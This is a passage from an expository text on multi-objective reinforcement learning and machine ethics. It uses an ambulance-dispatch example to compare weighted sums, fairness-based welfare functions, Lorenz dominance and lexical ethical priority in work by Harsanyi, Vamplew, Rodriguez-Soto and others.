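The best action would differ among the three cases even if the ambulance were in the same place with the same patients waiting. Some algorithms deal with this by making the policy depend on the time step, while others keep a record of past rewards. A timetable that alternates between the villages is enough if results are certain or only averages matter. If chance affects how many patients the ambulance reaches and the planner cares about the actual totals, he needs the record. Singh and colleagues let their agents see their running totals for this reason.

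What a village has received is part of what happens to its residents, so it belongs in a full description of the outcome. Gustafsson agrees that such descriptions should include everything the chooser cares about. A planner can therefore take past arrivals into account and still choose only by the outcomes that remain possible. A rule based on rejected options, such as one that forbids (5, 4) because (6, 4) was once available, cannot be defended this way, since the rejected option benefited nobody.

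There may be a moral reason to give more to a previously neglected village, or doing so may only balance the record, depending on what the record represents. The scoring function uses only numbers, so it gives the second village the same priority whether the ambulance failed to come because of contempt for the villagers or because a landslide closed the road. It would also give that priority if all the neglected residents had moved away and new people had moved in. In that case, the extra help would compensate nobody and would only balance the village's record.

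If the same people still live there, the past shortfall gives them a claim to extra protection now, because they have borne more than their share of a risk that a public service should spread fairly. Extra protection would reduce the difference over their lives. If the service also neglected them wrongly, it may owe them redress, but a running total doesn't show whether a shortfall came from wrongful neglect or bad luck. Neither claim automatically outweighs a present emergency. If one patient in the first village is dying and another in the second has a broken wrist, a planner who sends the ambulance to the second village because its total is lower is wrongly using the record as a substitute for the need it was meant to track.

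## Weights and welfare functions for choosing among Pareto-optimal policies

A planner can choose one policy from the Pareto front by turning each policy's value vector into a single number and picking the policy with the highest score. The simplest score is a weighted sum. The best-known argument for using one is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which was at issue in his dispute with Diamond over coin tosses.

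### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which give each possible outcome a known probability. It has three premises.

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries follow expected utility theory. There is then a utility function $u_i$ such that person $i$ prefers whichever lottery has the higher average of $u_i$.
2. The planner's preferences between lotteries also follow expected utility theory, with a function $u_0$.
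3. The planner obeys the ex ante Pareto principle. He prefers a lottery that gives someone a higher expected utility and no one a lower one, and he is indifferent between two lotteries if everyone else is.

It follows, in the notation of *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of everyone else's plus a constant:

$$u_0(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_iu_i(x)+b.$$

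The proof starts from the third premise. Since the planner is indifferent whenever everyone else is, his score for a lottery can depend only on the list $\mathbf{v}$ of people's expected utilities. Call that score $F(\mathbf{v})$. Now let chance choose between two lotteries with the lists $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v}'$, taking the first with probability $p$. Each person's expected utility is then the average of the two, and by the second premise so is the planner's:

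$$F\big(p\mathbf{v}+(1-p)\mathbf{v}'\big)=pF(\mathbf{v})+(1-p)F(\mathbf{v}').$$

A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights can all be positive because the planner also prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for no one.

Suppose each village's score is its utility. A planner who prefers C to both A and B must then prefer C to M by the second premise, but M to C by the third, so he has to give up one of the premises.

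Critics disagree about which premise to reject. Diamond rejected the second because of his coin-toss case, and Epstein and Segal followed him. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject the third because of their argument from full information. Mongin rejects it in cases of spurious unanimity. The theorem excludes these cases by assuming that the probabilities are known. The first two premises also require complete preferences, which people who believe in incommensurable options will not accept. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites work by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon on what remains of the theorem when each person has several utility functions instead of one.

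Sen and the economist John Weymark accept the mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem represent people's choices between lotteries and need not measure how well off people are. For example, a cautious person with well-being $w$ may choose the lottery with the highest average $\sqrt{w}$. If everyone does so, a planner with equal weights maximises the sum of the square roots, not total well-being. He is indifferent between well-being of (9, 1) and (4, 4) because both score 4, although total well-being is 10 in the first and 8 in the second.

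*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) bears on this objection. It considers a setting in which both Harsanyi's theorem and a similar theorem by Harvey hold. Harvey's theorem uses a different kind of utility, which compares the sizes of differences between options. In this setting, the two kinds of utility must coincide. The paper concludes that at least one of Harsanyi's premises is much stronger than it looks, though a defender of Harsanyi might welcome the result.

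*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* proves that if a planner keeps expected utility theory and violates the Pareto principle only slightly, his ranking stays close to a weighted sum. A slight violation is therefore not enough for him to prefer C to M. He must be willing to give up a gain of half an arrival a month in both villages.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone. But as *Measure of Morality* (2025) states, the unit and zero point of a person's utility function are arbitrary. Doubling one person's utilities doubles his influence on the sum without changing his preferences, so equal weights mean nothing until we decide how to compare people's units. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) finds fundamental problems in using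 the theorem to justify a welfare sum even where Harsanyi's analysis applies.

### From persons to moral values

Engineers use the same formula to combine safety, fairness and other values, but the theorem does not automatically support this. It relies on people's preferences between gambles, and a value such as promise-keeping has no preferences. Someone has to decide whether breaking one promise for certain is as bad as an even chance of breaking two, and the answer can't be inferred from anyone's choices.

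The Pareto premise also needs a new defence when it is applied to values instead of persons. It is attractive for persons because the planner acts on their behalf. When applied to values, it assumes that more of one value is better regardless of the others. But a torturer's pleasure may make his act worse, even though pleasure is usually good. If so, a planner cannot score pleasure and kindness separately and add the results.

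Fairness raises a further problem because it can be a property of a lottery as a whole. Under M, the gap between the villages' long-run averages is zero, although every month is unequal. A score based on the long-run gap is not an average of monthly scores, so it is not the kind of utility used in the theorem. Expected utility theory in its usual form also doesn't allow one value to have strict priority over another.

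### The dispute over a single reward

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that an agent could develop every ability associated with intelligence by maximising a single number, its reward. They acknowledged that an agent may have several objectives, but said that one number can represent a weighted combination of them.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a weighted sum can't select every Pareto-optimal policy, which is the problem that C illustrates. They also argued that an agent trained on one number has no basis for adapting when people change their minds about a trade-off, while an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adjust almost at once. They pointed out that animals have separate drives, such as pain, which calls for an immediate response, and hunger,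 which can wait for hours or days, even though evolution selects only for reproduction. They granted that some abilities, such as imitation, could develop from a single reward, but considered a single reward too risky as a basis for general AI because it made unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely.

Silver and his co-authors called multi-objective learning a special case, but Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is the special case because it is a vector with one entry. The reply is mathematically correct, but an agent with a vector reward still needs a rule for choosing an action, and that rule has to settle the same trade-offs.

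David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a service may use either of two dispatch rules but must use the same one in both villages. Let $T$ be the highest possible total reward, and suppose that using the first rule everywhere and using the second rule everywhere both earn $T$. The two policies that mix the rules contain the same four pairings of rule and village, so together they also earn $2T$, and at least one of them must earn $T$ or more. Such a reward therefore cannot favour both uniform policies over both mixed ones, although a reward that also depends on what the service did in the other village can.

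In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues showed that a single reward is enough if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and another condition about time. The dispute therefore depends partly on Harsanyi's second premise. A planner who wants each month to be fair can record running totals in the state and give a reward at the end of the month equal to the lower total. But if he ranks M above both A and B because M gives the villages equal chances, no reward for individual months can represent his preference, since M's average reward always lies between A's and B's.

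### Functions that favour the worse-off

A welfare function scores a list of people's results. Here it scores the villages' expected results, so M counts as perfectly equal even though it serves one village badly every month.

The sum and the minimum are the most familiar functions. Choosing the policy with the highest minimum is called maximin and is associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the scores. The generalised Gini function arranges the scores from lowest to highest, $v_{(1)}\le v_{(2)}\le\dots$, and gives lower scores more weight:

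$$\text{GGF}_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{v})=\sum_i w_i\,v_{(i)},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

With two thirds of the weight on the worse-off village, A scores $\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times10=4$.

| Function | A (10, 1) | C (5, 5) | M (5.5, 5.5) | Is a top-scoring policy always Pareto-optimal? | What must be comparable between villages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 10 | 11 | yes | gains and losses |
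| Minimum | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | no, because a dominated policy can tie for first place | who is worse off |
| Nash product | 10 | 25 | 30.25 | yes, if some policy gives every village more than zero | neither, but each village's score needs a meaningful zero |
| Generalised Gini | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | yes | both gains and who is worse off |

Leximin compares policies by their worst-off village and, if they tie, by the next worst-off, and so on. Unlike the minimum, it therefore prefers (5, 6) to (5, 5), and a policy that it ranks first is always Pareto-optimal. It ranks M first, then C, then A. But it prefers (5.1, 5.1) to (5, 12), because no gain to the better-off village can make up for a tenth of an arrival lost by the worse-off one. The generalised Gini function with the same weights as before scores these policies 5.1 and about 7.3, so it prefers (5, 12).

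The last column of the table matters because the result can depend on how the villages' scores are measured. In the earlier variant, the first village has 120 emergencies a month and the second has twelve. If the scores are the shares of emergencies that the ambulance reaches in time, A reaches about 8% in each village. C reaches about 4% in the first and 42% in the second, and M does only slightly better than C in each. The minimum is now highest under A. The Nash product is still highest under M, because dividing all of one village's scores by the same number divides every policy's product by that number.

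The ranking by product depends on which benefits the planner counts. Suppose a neighbouring service already reaches six further emergencies a month in the second village. If the planner counts these, the vectors become (10, 7) for A, (5, 11) for C and (5.5, 11.5) for M. The products are then 70, 55 and 63.25, so A now comes first. The planner has to decide whether fairness concerns only what this ambulance provides or everything the villagers receive.

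For two villages, the generalised Gini function gives the same ranking as the earlier formula that subtracts $k$ times the gap from the sum. A weight of two thirds on the worse-served village corresponds to $k=\tfrac13$. Moving from A to C gives the worse-served village four more arrivals and the other village five fewer. C therefore ranks higher only if an arrival for the worse-served village counts more than 1.25 times as much as one for the other, which means a weight above five ninths on the worse-served village.

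### Lorenz dominance

Lorenz dominance ranks some pairs of policies without fixing the weights. It compares running totals of the villages' scores, added from lowest to highest. The first total is the worst-off village's score, the second is the sum of the two lowest scores, and so on. One policy Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals Pareto-dominate the other's. The running totals for A, C and M are (1, 11), (5, 10) and (5.5, 11). M dominates both A and C, but neither of those dominates the other, because A has a higher total and a lower minimum than C.

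The ranking reflects the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a transfer from someone better off to someone worse off is an improvement as long as it does not reverse their positions. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of transferring three units to turn (8, 0) into (5, 3). The total stays at 8 while the minimum rises from 0 to 3, so (5, 3) Lorenz-dominates (8, 0).

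If one policy Lorenz-dominates another, every generalised Gini function with decreasing weights ranks it higher. With two villages, this follows because the function equals $(w_1-w_2)$ times the minimum plus $w_2$ times the sum, and both multipliers are positive. If neither policy dominates, the ranking depends on the weights, as it does for A and C.

Among the five ambulance policies, only M is undominated in this sense. If M is unavailable, A, B and C all remain, so the test removes no policies from the Pareto front. Michailidis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which (3, 4) does not Lorenz-dominate (8, 0), as a limitation of the criterion when one score is very large.

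Michailidis and colleagues also introduce a weaker test with an adjustable parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It compares the vectors $\lambda\,\sigma(\mathbf{v})+(1-\lambda)L(\mathbf{v})$, where $\sigma(\mathbf{v})$ lists the scores from lowest to highest and $L(\mathbf{v})$ lists their running totals. At $\lambda=0$ the test is Lorenz dominance. At $\lambda=1$ it is Pareto dominance except that it ignores which village gets which score, so (4, 2) beats (1, 3) because (2, 4) does. They prove that raising $\lambda$ never removes a policy from the undominated set, which always lies within the Pareto front.

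Whether a policy is permitted at a given $\lambda$ depends on the available alternatives. M excludes A only at $\lambda=0$, because the two have the same total and any higher $\lambda$ gives extra credit for A's ten arrivals. The policy with the vector (9.9, 9) does not exclude A under the ordinary Pareto test, but here it excludes A at every $\lambda$ up to 0.9875.

### Experiments with fair policies

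Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, applied the generalised Gini function to deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to choose actions. They wanted policies to be Pareto-optimal, to treat equals equally and to satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle. They adapted three standard algorithms and tested them on protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling traffic lights for four roads, and sharing bandwidth among sixteen computers.

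In each problem, the adapted algorithms had higher generalised Gini scores than the originals and spread the results more evenly, but their average results were somewhat worse. For instance, the average wait at the traffic lights was longer.

The weights in these experiments halve with each step from the worst-off to the best-off. With two objectives, the worse-off gets two thirds of the weight, as in the ambulance table. With sixteen computers, a unit of bandwidth for the worst-off counts 32,768 times as much as one for the best-off. A planner might accept a ratio of 2 to 1 but find 32,768 to 1 absurd, although both come from the same rule.

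Applying the function to the otters and abalone raises a different doubt, because the function treats its entries as interchangeable. A predator and its prey do not have claims to equal population densities in the way that two villages may have claims to equal service.

Michailidis and colleagues tested Lorenz dominance on the design of a new public transport line. They divided Xi'an into 841 squares and Amsterdam into 1,645, then sorted the squares into two to ten groups by average house price. The agent builds the line square by square, and each group's score is the share of its travel demand that the line meets. The researchers took Xi'an's demand figures from a month of movement data from 25 million mobile phones and estimated Amsterdam's with a formula.

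They compared two neural networks that each learn several policies at once. One is trained to find the whole Pareto front, and the other focuses on policies that no other policy Lorenz-dominates. Each network trained for up to 30,000 steps, and the results are averages over five runs. For Xi'an, the table gives normalised hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores the learned policies match or dominate.

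| Number of groups | Network seeking the Pareto front | Network seeking the Lorenz front |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The fairness-based network scores higher on hypervolume with five or more groups, even though hypervolume does not reward fairness. This is probably because the Pareto front grows with the number of groups. With ten groups, the other network ended up with more than sixty policies, while the focus on fairness left the fairness-based network with fewer than ten, which it could learn better.

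The Lorenz network also did better at every number of groups on a score that multiplies the total by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. This is less surprising because the score rewards equality, which the network is designed to favour. For two groups, the score is the same as the earlier formula with $k=0.5$. Equality between house-price groups may also hide large differences within them, and a share of travel demand counts a trip to hospital the same as a trip to the cinema.

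Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to produce a fair policy for any weights a user chooses. The simplest of their three methods uses the generalised Gini function in place of a weighted sum. The second lets the agent see what each objective has received so far, and the third also lets it act at random. They tested the methods on the otters and abalone, on gathering three kinds of resources in a small grid, and on advertising seven products, with five runs each.

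Their methods had the highest generalised Gini scores in all three problems, which is what they were trained to maximise. In the resource problem, the third method had a hypervolume of 2.44 million, against 1.75 million for the best older method. In the other two problems, its hypervolume lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

The paper claims that the convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every weighted sum, always contains a best policy by the generalised Gini function. Without M, this is false in the ambulance case. The function gives C 5 and A and B 4 each, but C is not best for any weighted sum. The proof finds the best policy for each fixed assignment of weights to villages, whereas the generalised Gini function always puts the larger weight on whichever village is worse off. With two thirds of the weight fixed on the first village, A is best and scores 7,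 but the function gives it only 4. The claim holds if the service may mix policies at random, because it can then combine A and B into M.

The paper also argues that remembering past rewards makes policies fairer, as it did in the choice of weekly rotas. But Siddique and colleagues had proved in 2020 that if policies may act at random, some policy without memory is always among the best for expected totals. Memory matters when policies must be deterministic or when the planner cares about actual rather than expected totals.

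### Inferring weights from decisions

A planner may use weights without stating them. In *Ethics2vec*, Bontempi (2025) proposes a way to recover them from an agent's behaviour. His simplest case is an agent that chooses between two actions, such as a car that brakes or keeps going when the object ahead may be a pedestrian or a bag. The car brakes whenever its estimate of the danger exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold would avoid more collisions but cause more needless braking.

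If the threshold minimises the agent's average loss, these two effects must balance at the margin. Let $L_{FP}$ be the loss from a false alarm and $L_{FN}$ the loss from a missed danger. Then

$$\frac{L_{FP}}{L_{FN}}=\frac{d\,\text{TPR}}{d\,\text{FPR}}\cdot\frac{P_P}{P_N},$$

where TPR is the share of real dangers for which the agent brakes, FPR is the share of harmless objects for which it brakes, and $P_P$ and $P_N$ are the proportions of dangerous and harmless objects. An ambulance service faces the same choice when it decides which calls to treat as urgent. If a slightly lower threshold would catch one more real emergency a year and cause twenty more needless urgent trips, the current threshold implies that a missed emergency is as bad as twenty needless trips.

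Bontempi tested the method on twenty simulated agents with different loss ratios and recovered the ratios from their decisions. He then simulated a car that has four hours to drive 250 kilometres, using ten different rules for its speed. Driving faster raises the risk of an accident and lowers the risk of being late, and the rate at which each risk changes reveals how the rule weighs them. If driving slightly faster would cause one more accident and prevent 1,000 late arrivals per million trips, the chosen speed treats one accident as equivalent to 1,000 late arrivals. (Over a whole trip, the ratio of weights should come from the summed changes in each risk. The paper's formula instead adds up the ratios from each step, which gives a different answer.)

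The method assumes that the agent maximizes some weighted sum, which may not be true. Suppose an observer tries to infer the first village's weight from a service that runs C when it could run A or B. Preferring C to A implies a weight below four ninths, and preferring C to B implies one above five ninths. No weight meets both conditions, although a planner using the Nash product would choose C without inconsistency. An agent may also set a bad threshold by mistake, and the observer would then attribute to it values that its designers never held.

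Bontempi adds that someone who accepts an agent's behaviour implicitly accepts its weights. In his example, a car trained in the Arizona desert drives in central Naples, and a driver who accepts its style gives human life less weight than the designers intended. But she may not know how the car trades off risks, or may have no better car to choose. The inferred weights are useful for showing her the trade-off and asking whether she agrees with it.

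### What a choice of weights can justify

If the service may mix policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some positive weights. Someone who adjusts the weights until they produce his favourite policy has therefore given no argument for it. The size of a change in the weights can also be a poor guide to its effect. Policy A is best for any weight above 0.5 on the first village, so raising that weight from 0.6 to 0.9 changes nothing. But lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 replaces A with B, which gives the first village nine fewer timely arrivals a month and the second village nine more.

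Weights can support a policy when the reasons for them do not depend on which policy they favour. The principle that equally needy people have equal claims rules out giving one village more weight merely because of who lives there. Together with the Pareto and Pigou–Dalton principles, it selects M from the five policies when applied to their expected vectors, without anyone having to choose numerical weights. These are moral principles, and a planner who rejects M because it leaves the villages unequal in individual months would have to apply them to actual results rather than expected ones.

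If M is unavailable, the same principles leave A, B and C. The planner then has to decide whether an arrival in the worse-served village is worth more than 1.25 times one in the other. The planner can't get the answer from the formula, but this question is clearer than asking which policy is fairest, and the villagers can debate it and hold the planner to the answer in later decisions.

This works less well for objectives that are not people's shares of a benefit. None of the functions in the table ranks D above C, because they depend only on arrivals. Suppose the planner adds the share of promises that the service keeps, which is 1 under D and, say, 0.9 under C. The generalised Gini function with halving weights then scores D about 2.3 and C about 2.7. If he records the same shares as percentages, D scores about 17.7 and C about 17.1. The change of units reverses the ranking because it moves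 promise-keeping from the position of the worst-off member of the group to that of the best-off. The function provides no basis for deciding how much a kept promise is worth compared with a patient reached in time.

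## Ethical-optimal policies and the priority of moral objectives

A planner who can't say how many timely arrivals a kept promise is worth could avoid the question by giving promises strict priority. He would find the policies that keep the most promises, then choose the one among them with the most timely arrivals. Some researchers in machine ethics give an agent's moral objective this kind of priority. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) define an ethical-optimal policy exactly in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*.

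### Norms, praise and the individual task

Their agent has an ordinary task, such as reaching a destination quickly, and earns an individual reward $R_0$ for doing it well. It also earns an ethical reward, which the designer derives from a moral value such as civility. They define a moral value as a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or requires an action, together with a function that rates actions from −1 to 1 by how strongly they demote or promote the value. Prohibited actions must be rated below zero, and required actions at zero or above. The ratings let the designer credit actions that are good but not obligatory, such as acts of charity.

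The ethical reward is the sum of a normative part, $R_N$, and an evaluative part, $R_E$. $R_N$ is −1 for every norm the agent violates, either by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something required. $R_E$ is the action's rating if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. A blameworthy but permitted action therefore does not reduce the agent's ethical reward.

Let $V_0$, $V_N$ and $V_E$ be a policy's expected totals of the three rewards. A policy $\pi$ is ethical if

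$$V_N^{\pi}=0\quad\text{and}\quad V_E^{\pi}=\max_{\pi'}V_E^{\pi'},$$

and it is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest $V_0$ of all ethical policies. The individual objective breaks ties between ethical policies and has no other influence.

Under this definition of "ethical", an agent that violates no norm is still not ethical if it could have earned more praise. Being ethical therefore requires charity, even though the ratings treat charity as going beyond duty. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues grant that the definition seems too restrictive, but they defend it as an assumption that their guarantees depend on, much as game theorists assume that a rational agent always maximises its utility.

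They also assume that an ethical policy exists, meaning one that earns the most praise possible without violating any norm. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose the ambulance service gives each timely arrival a rating of 1 and prohibits turning back from a patient. Suppose also, leaving out M, that the ambulance turns back once a month under A, B and C. A and B earn the most praise, with eleven timely arrivals each, but violate the norm. D respects the norm but earns only eight. No policy is therefore ethical. The ethical totals are 10 for A and B, 9 for C and 8 for D, so an agent that maximised the ethical reward would turn back from a patient every month.

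In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of this work, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar say that splitting the ethical reward in two prevents an agent from collecting praise while ignoring norms. But they then add the two parts together, so the split prevents this only when norms and praise don't conflict.

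### When an ethical-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal

An ethical-optimal policy is always Pareto-optimal on the individual and ethical scores. Ethical policies have the highest achievable ethical score, and an ethical-optimal policy has the highest individual score among them. A policy that dominated it would have to match its ethical score and exceed its individual score, which no policy can do.

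This argument depends on the tie-break. A policy of behaving perfectly and then wandering about for an hour before going to work may be ethical, but behaving perfectly and going straight to work dominates it.

A Pareto-optimal policy need not be ethical-optimal, since policies that trade ethical score for individual gain can also be on the Pareto front. An ethical-optimal policy is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal only on the scores in the model. For instance, when keeping promises is the ethical objective, D is ethical-optimal but dominated on the village scores.

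### Finding a large enough weight

Standard learning algorithms maximise a single number, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues combine the rewards into $R_0+w_e(R_N+R_E)$. They then look for an ethical weight $w_e$ at which every policy that maximises the combined reward is ethical-optimal. They call this ethical embedding. In the following invented example, Z is the ethical-optimal policy:

| Policy | Individual score | Ethical score | Total at $w_e=1$ | Total at $w_e=2$ | Total at $w_e=4$ |
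|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 7 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Z | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 16 |

Z beats X at any weight above 2 but beats Y only above 3, so the weight must exceed 3. At exactly 3, Y and Z tie at 13, and the agent might learn either. If Y's ethical score were 2.99, the weight would have to exceed 300, because choosing Z over Y would still lose 3 on the individual objective but gain only 0.01 on the ethical one.

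In general, if $V_e$ is the ethical total and an asterisk marks the ethical-optimal policy, the weight must satisfy

$$w_e>\frac{V_0^{\rho}-V_0^{*}}{V_e^{*}-V_e^{\rho}}$$

for every unethical policy $\rho$. The denominator is always positive, so each unethical policy requires only a finite weight. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies that choose by the current state alone. One of them requires the largest weight, and anything above that is enough for all of them. Random policies don't change this, because a random policy can't have a higher weighted total than the best deterministic one.

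With infinitely many policies, there may be no such weight. Suppose a car can exceed its safest speed by any amount $t$ between 0 and 1, with individual and ethical scores of $(4+t,\;3-t^2)$. If the ethical weight $w_e$ is at least 1, the car's best choice is $t=1/(2w_e)$. At a weight of 100, the car exceeds the safest speed by 0.005, and no finite weight reduces the excess to zero. For most purposes this is harmless, since the car's ethical score is only 0.000025 below the maximum of 3.

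To find the smallest sufficient weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first compute the policies that are best for some positive weights. They then compare the two with the highest ethical scores, here Z and Y. They want the smallest weight because it changes the agent's original environment as little as possible.

### The Public Civility Game

Their test case is a small grid on which two agents travel to their destinations. The agent on the left learns, and garbage blocks its path. It can push the garbage aside, at the risk of hitting the other agent, or take it to a bin, which is safe but slower. The agent on the right follows a fixed routine, except that it has a 50% chance of standing still on the first move.

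The learning agent's individual reward is 20 on arrival and −1 at every other step. Hitting the other agent earns an ethical reward of −1, and putting the garbage in a bin earns 1. Three policies are best for some weight:

| Policy | Individual score | Ethical score | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: pushes the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below about 5.2 |
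| Regimented: avoids hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between about 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: takes the garbage to a bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The discount factor of 0.7 makes these scores hard to interpret. If we work backwards, an individual score of 4.67 corresponds to arriving on the fourth move and 0.59 to arriving on the sixth, so binning the garbage takes the agent two extra moves. The Regimented policy's scores are consistent with an agent that bins the garbage half the time. With those arrival times and no discounting, the Ethical policy would beat the other two at any weight above about 1.3, so the figure of 7 doesn't measure how much civility matters.

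The earlier paper uses the same game with ethical rewards ten times as large, so the weight has to exceed only 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set it to 0.71 and trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The agent learned to use the bin, and its scores settled after fewer than 1,500 of the 5,000 training rounds. This was expected, since the weight makes binning optimal and Q-learning finds an optimal policy given enough training. The result confirms that the method works on this problem, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe as far from realistic.

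The 2022 article changed the scale of the ethical rewards, but its section on learning still gives the weight as 0.71. With the article's own rewards, that weight would make the Unethical policy optimal. This is probably a slip in the text, but it shows how easily a change of scale can make a safe weight unsafe.

### The 2018 case against weighted sums

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), Peter Vamplew and four co-authors had already argued against relying on weighted sums. Ethical, legal and safety frameworks all involve factors that can conflict, and Vamplew's team recommended scoring each factor separately and choosing actions by a non-linear rule. According to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, one of the team's objections is that an agent's behaviour under a weighted sum depends heavily on the relative scale of its individual rewards.

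Ethical embedding answers this objection for a known environment, because the designer calculates the weight from the actual scores. But a weight that works in one environment can fail in another. If a new policy with scores of (8, 2.5) joined X, Y and Z, it would total 18 at a weight of 4, while Z would total 16. The weight would have to exceed 8 for Z to total more than the new policy.

This matters most for rules that an agent should never break. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to buy an item and must never steal it. A penalty large enough to stop the robot from stealing a cheap item might not stop it from stealing an expensive one. The designer would have to recalculate the weight whenever the robot's options changed, and would need an accurate model of those options to do so.

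### Several values in a fixed order

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) extend the method to several values with a fixed order of priority. They treat the agent's own task as one of these values and call it achievement. They hold that the end doesn't justify the means, so achievement can't come first, but it can rank above some of the other values.

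An ethical policy is now one that comes first in the lexical order. It does best on the top value, then does best on the next value among the policies that tie on the top one, and so on. In their example, an agent chooses once among four actions. The third value has the highest priority, then the first, then the second:

| Action | First value | Second value | Third value | Total with weights (10, 1, 100) | Total with weights (1, 1, 1) |
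|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 5 | 4 | −1 | −46 | 8 |
| $a_2$ | 1 | −2 | 8 | 808 | 7 |
| $a_3$ | 4 | 3 | 8 | 843 | 15 |
| $a_4$ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 253 | 10 |

The lexical order is $a_3$, $a_2$, $a_4$, $a_1$. The weights (10, 1, 100) reproduce it, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that the smaller weights (3, 1, 4) also put $a_3$ first. Equal weights do too, but put $a_2$ last. If $a_3$ became unavailable, an agent with equal weights would choose $a_4$, although $a_2$ does far better on the most important value. Embedding requires only that the weights rank the right policy first, so they need not reflect the designer's priorities in any other situation.

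They prove that suitable weights exist in every finite environment. With two values, the argument is the same as for X, Y and Z. With more, one can find weights for all the values except the top one, use them to combine those values into a single score, and then apply the two-value argument to that score and the top value. Every policy that comes first in some lexical order is therefore also best for some weighted sum. In the ambulance example, giving the first village priority selects A and giving the second priority selects B, but neither order selects C.

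Their algorithm handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours on artificially generated environments. The computation required grew exponentially with the number of values, so adding many more would soon become impractical.

The journal article *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents the developed version. Its main example is a self-driving car whose values are safety, achievement and comfort. The car learns different behaviour when the order of the values changes. The designer therefore has to justify the order of the values as well as the choice of them, and a proof that the car will follow whichever order it is given can't help with that.

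### Lexical priority without weights

A designer can also impose a lexical order directly. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms that maximise one reward, then maximise a second without giving up any of the first, and so on. They proved that these algorithms converge to lexically optimal policies, and used the algorithms to impose safety constraints on agents. With a lexical order, the designer doesn't have to recalculate weights, because no individual gain can compensate for an ethical loss.

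That is also the main objection to lexical priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which derives lexical objectives from axioms about preferences, notes that an infinitesimal gain on the top objective outweighs a large gain on the next. If Y scores 2.99 instead of 2, a lexical agent still chooses Z and gives up 3 individual points for 0.01 ethical ones. Whether this is absurd depends on what the points measure. Choosing Z is clearly right if 0.01 is a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing someone and 3 is a few minutes' delay, but it is excessive if 0.01 is a scrap of litter and 3 is an hour of somebody's working day.

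The Public Civility Game avoids the problem by having only one piece of garbage. On a street with endless garbage, an agent that must earn as much praise as possible would keep picking it up and might never get to work.

Chance makes the problem worse, because a lower-priority objective counts only when policies tie on the higher one, and two policies rarely have exactly the same probability of causing harm. Suppose an ambulance service gives absolute priority to avoiding collisions. Every trip carries some risk of collision, so the best policy under that priority is to keep the ambulances in the garage, however many patients need them.

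*Beyond Scalar Rewards* suggests that lexical priority may suit a critical safety requirement, and compares it to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The highest law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. An ambulance service that counted harm through inaction would have a reason to send the ambulance. But it would then have to weigh deaths from collisions against deaths from late arrivals within its top objective, so lexical priority would not remove the trade-off.

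### Thresholds and constraints

The usual reply to the objection is to give the moral objective priority only up to a threshold. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adopts such a thresholded lexical order as suitable for self-driving cars. In the simplest version, the planner compares policies by $\min(V_e,t)$, the ethical score capped at a threshold $t$, and breaks ties by the individual score.

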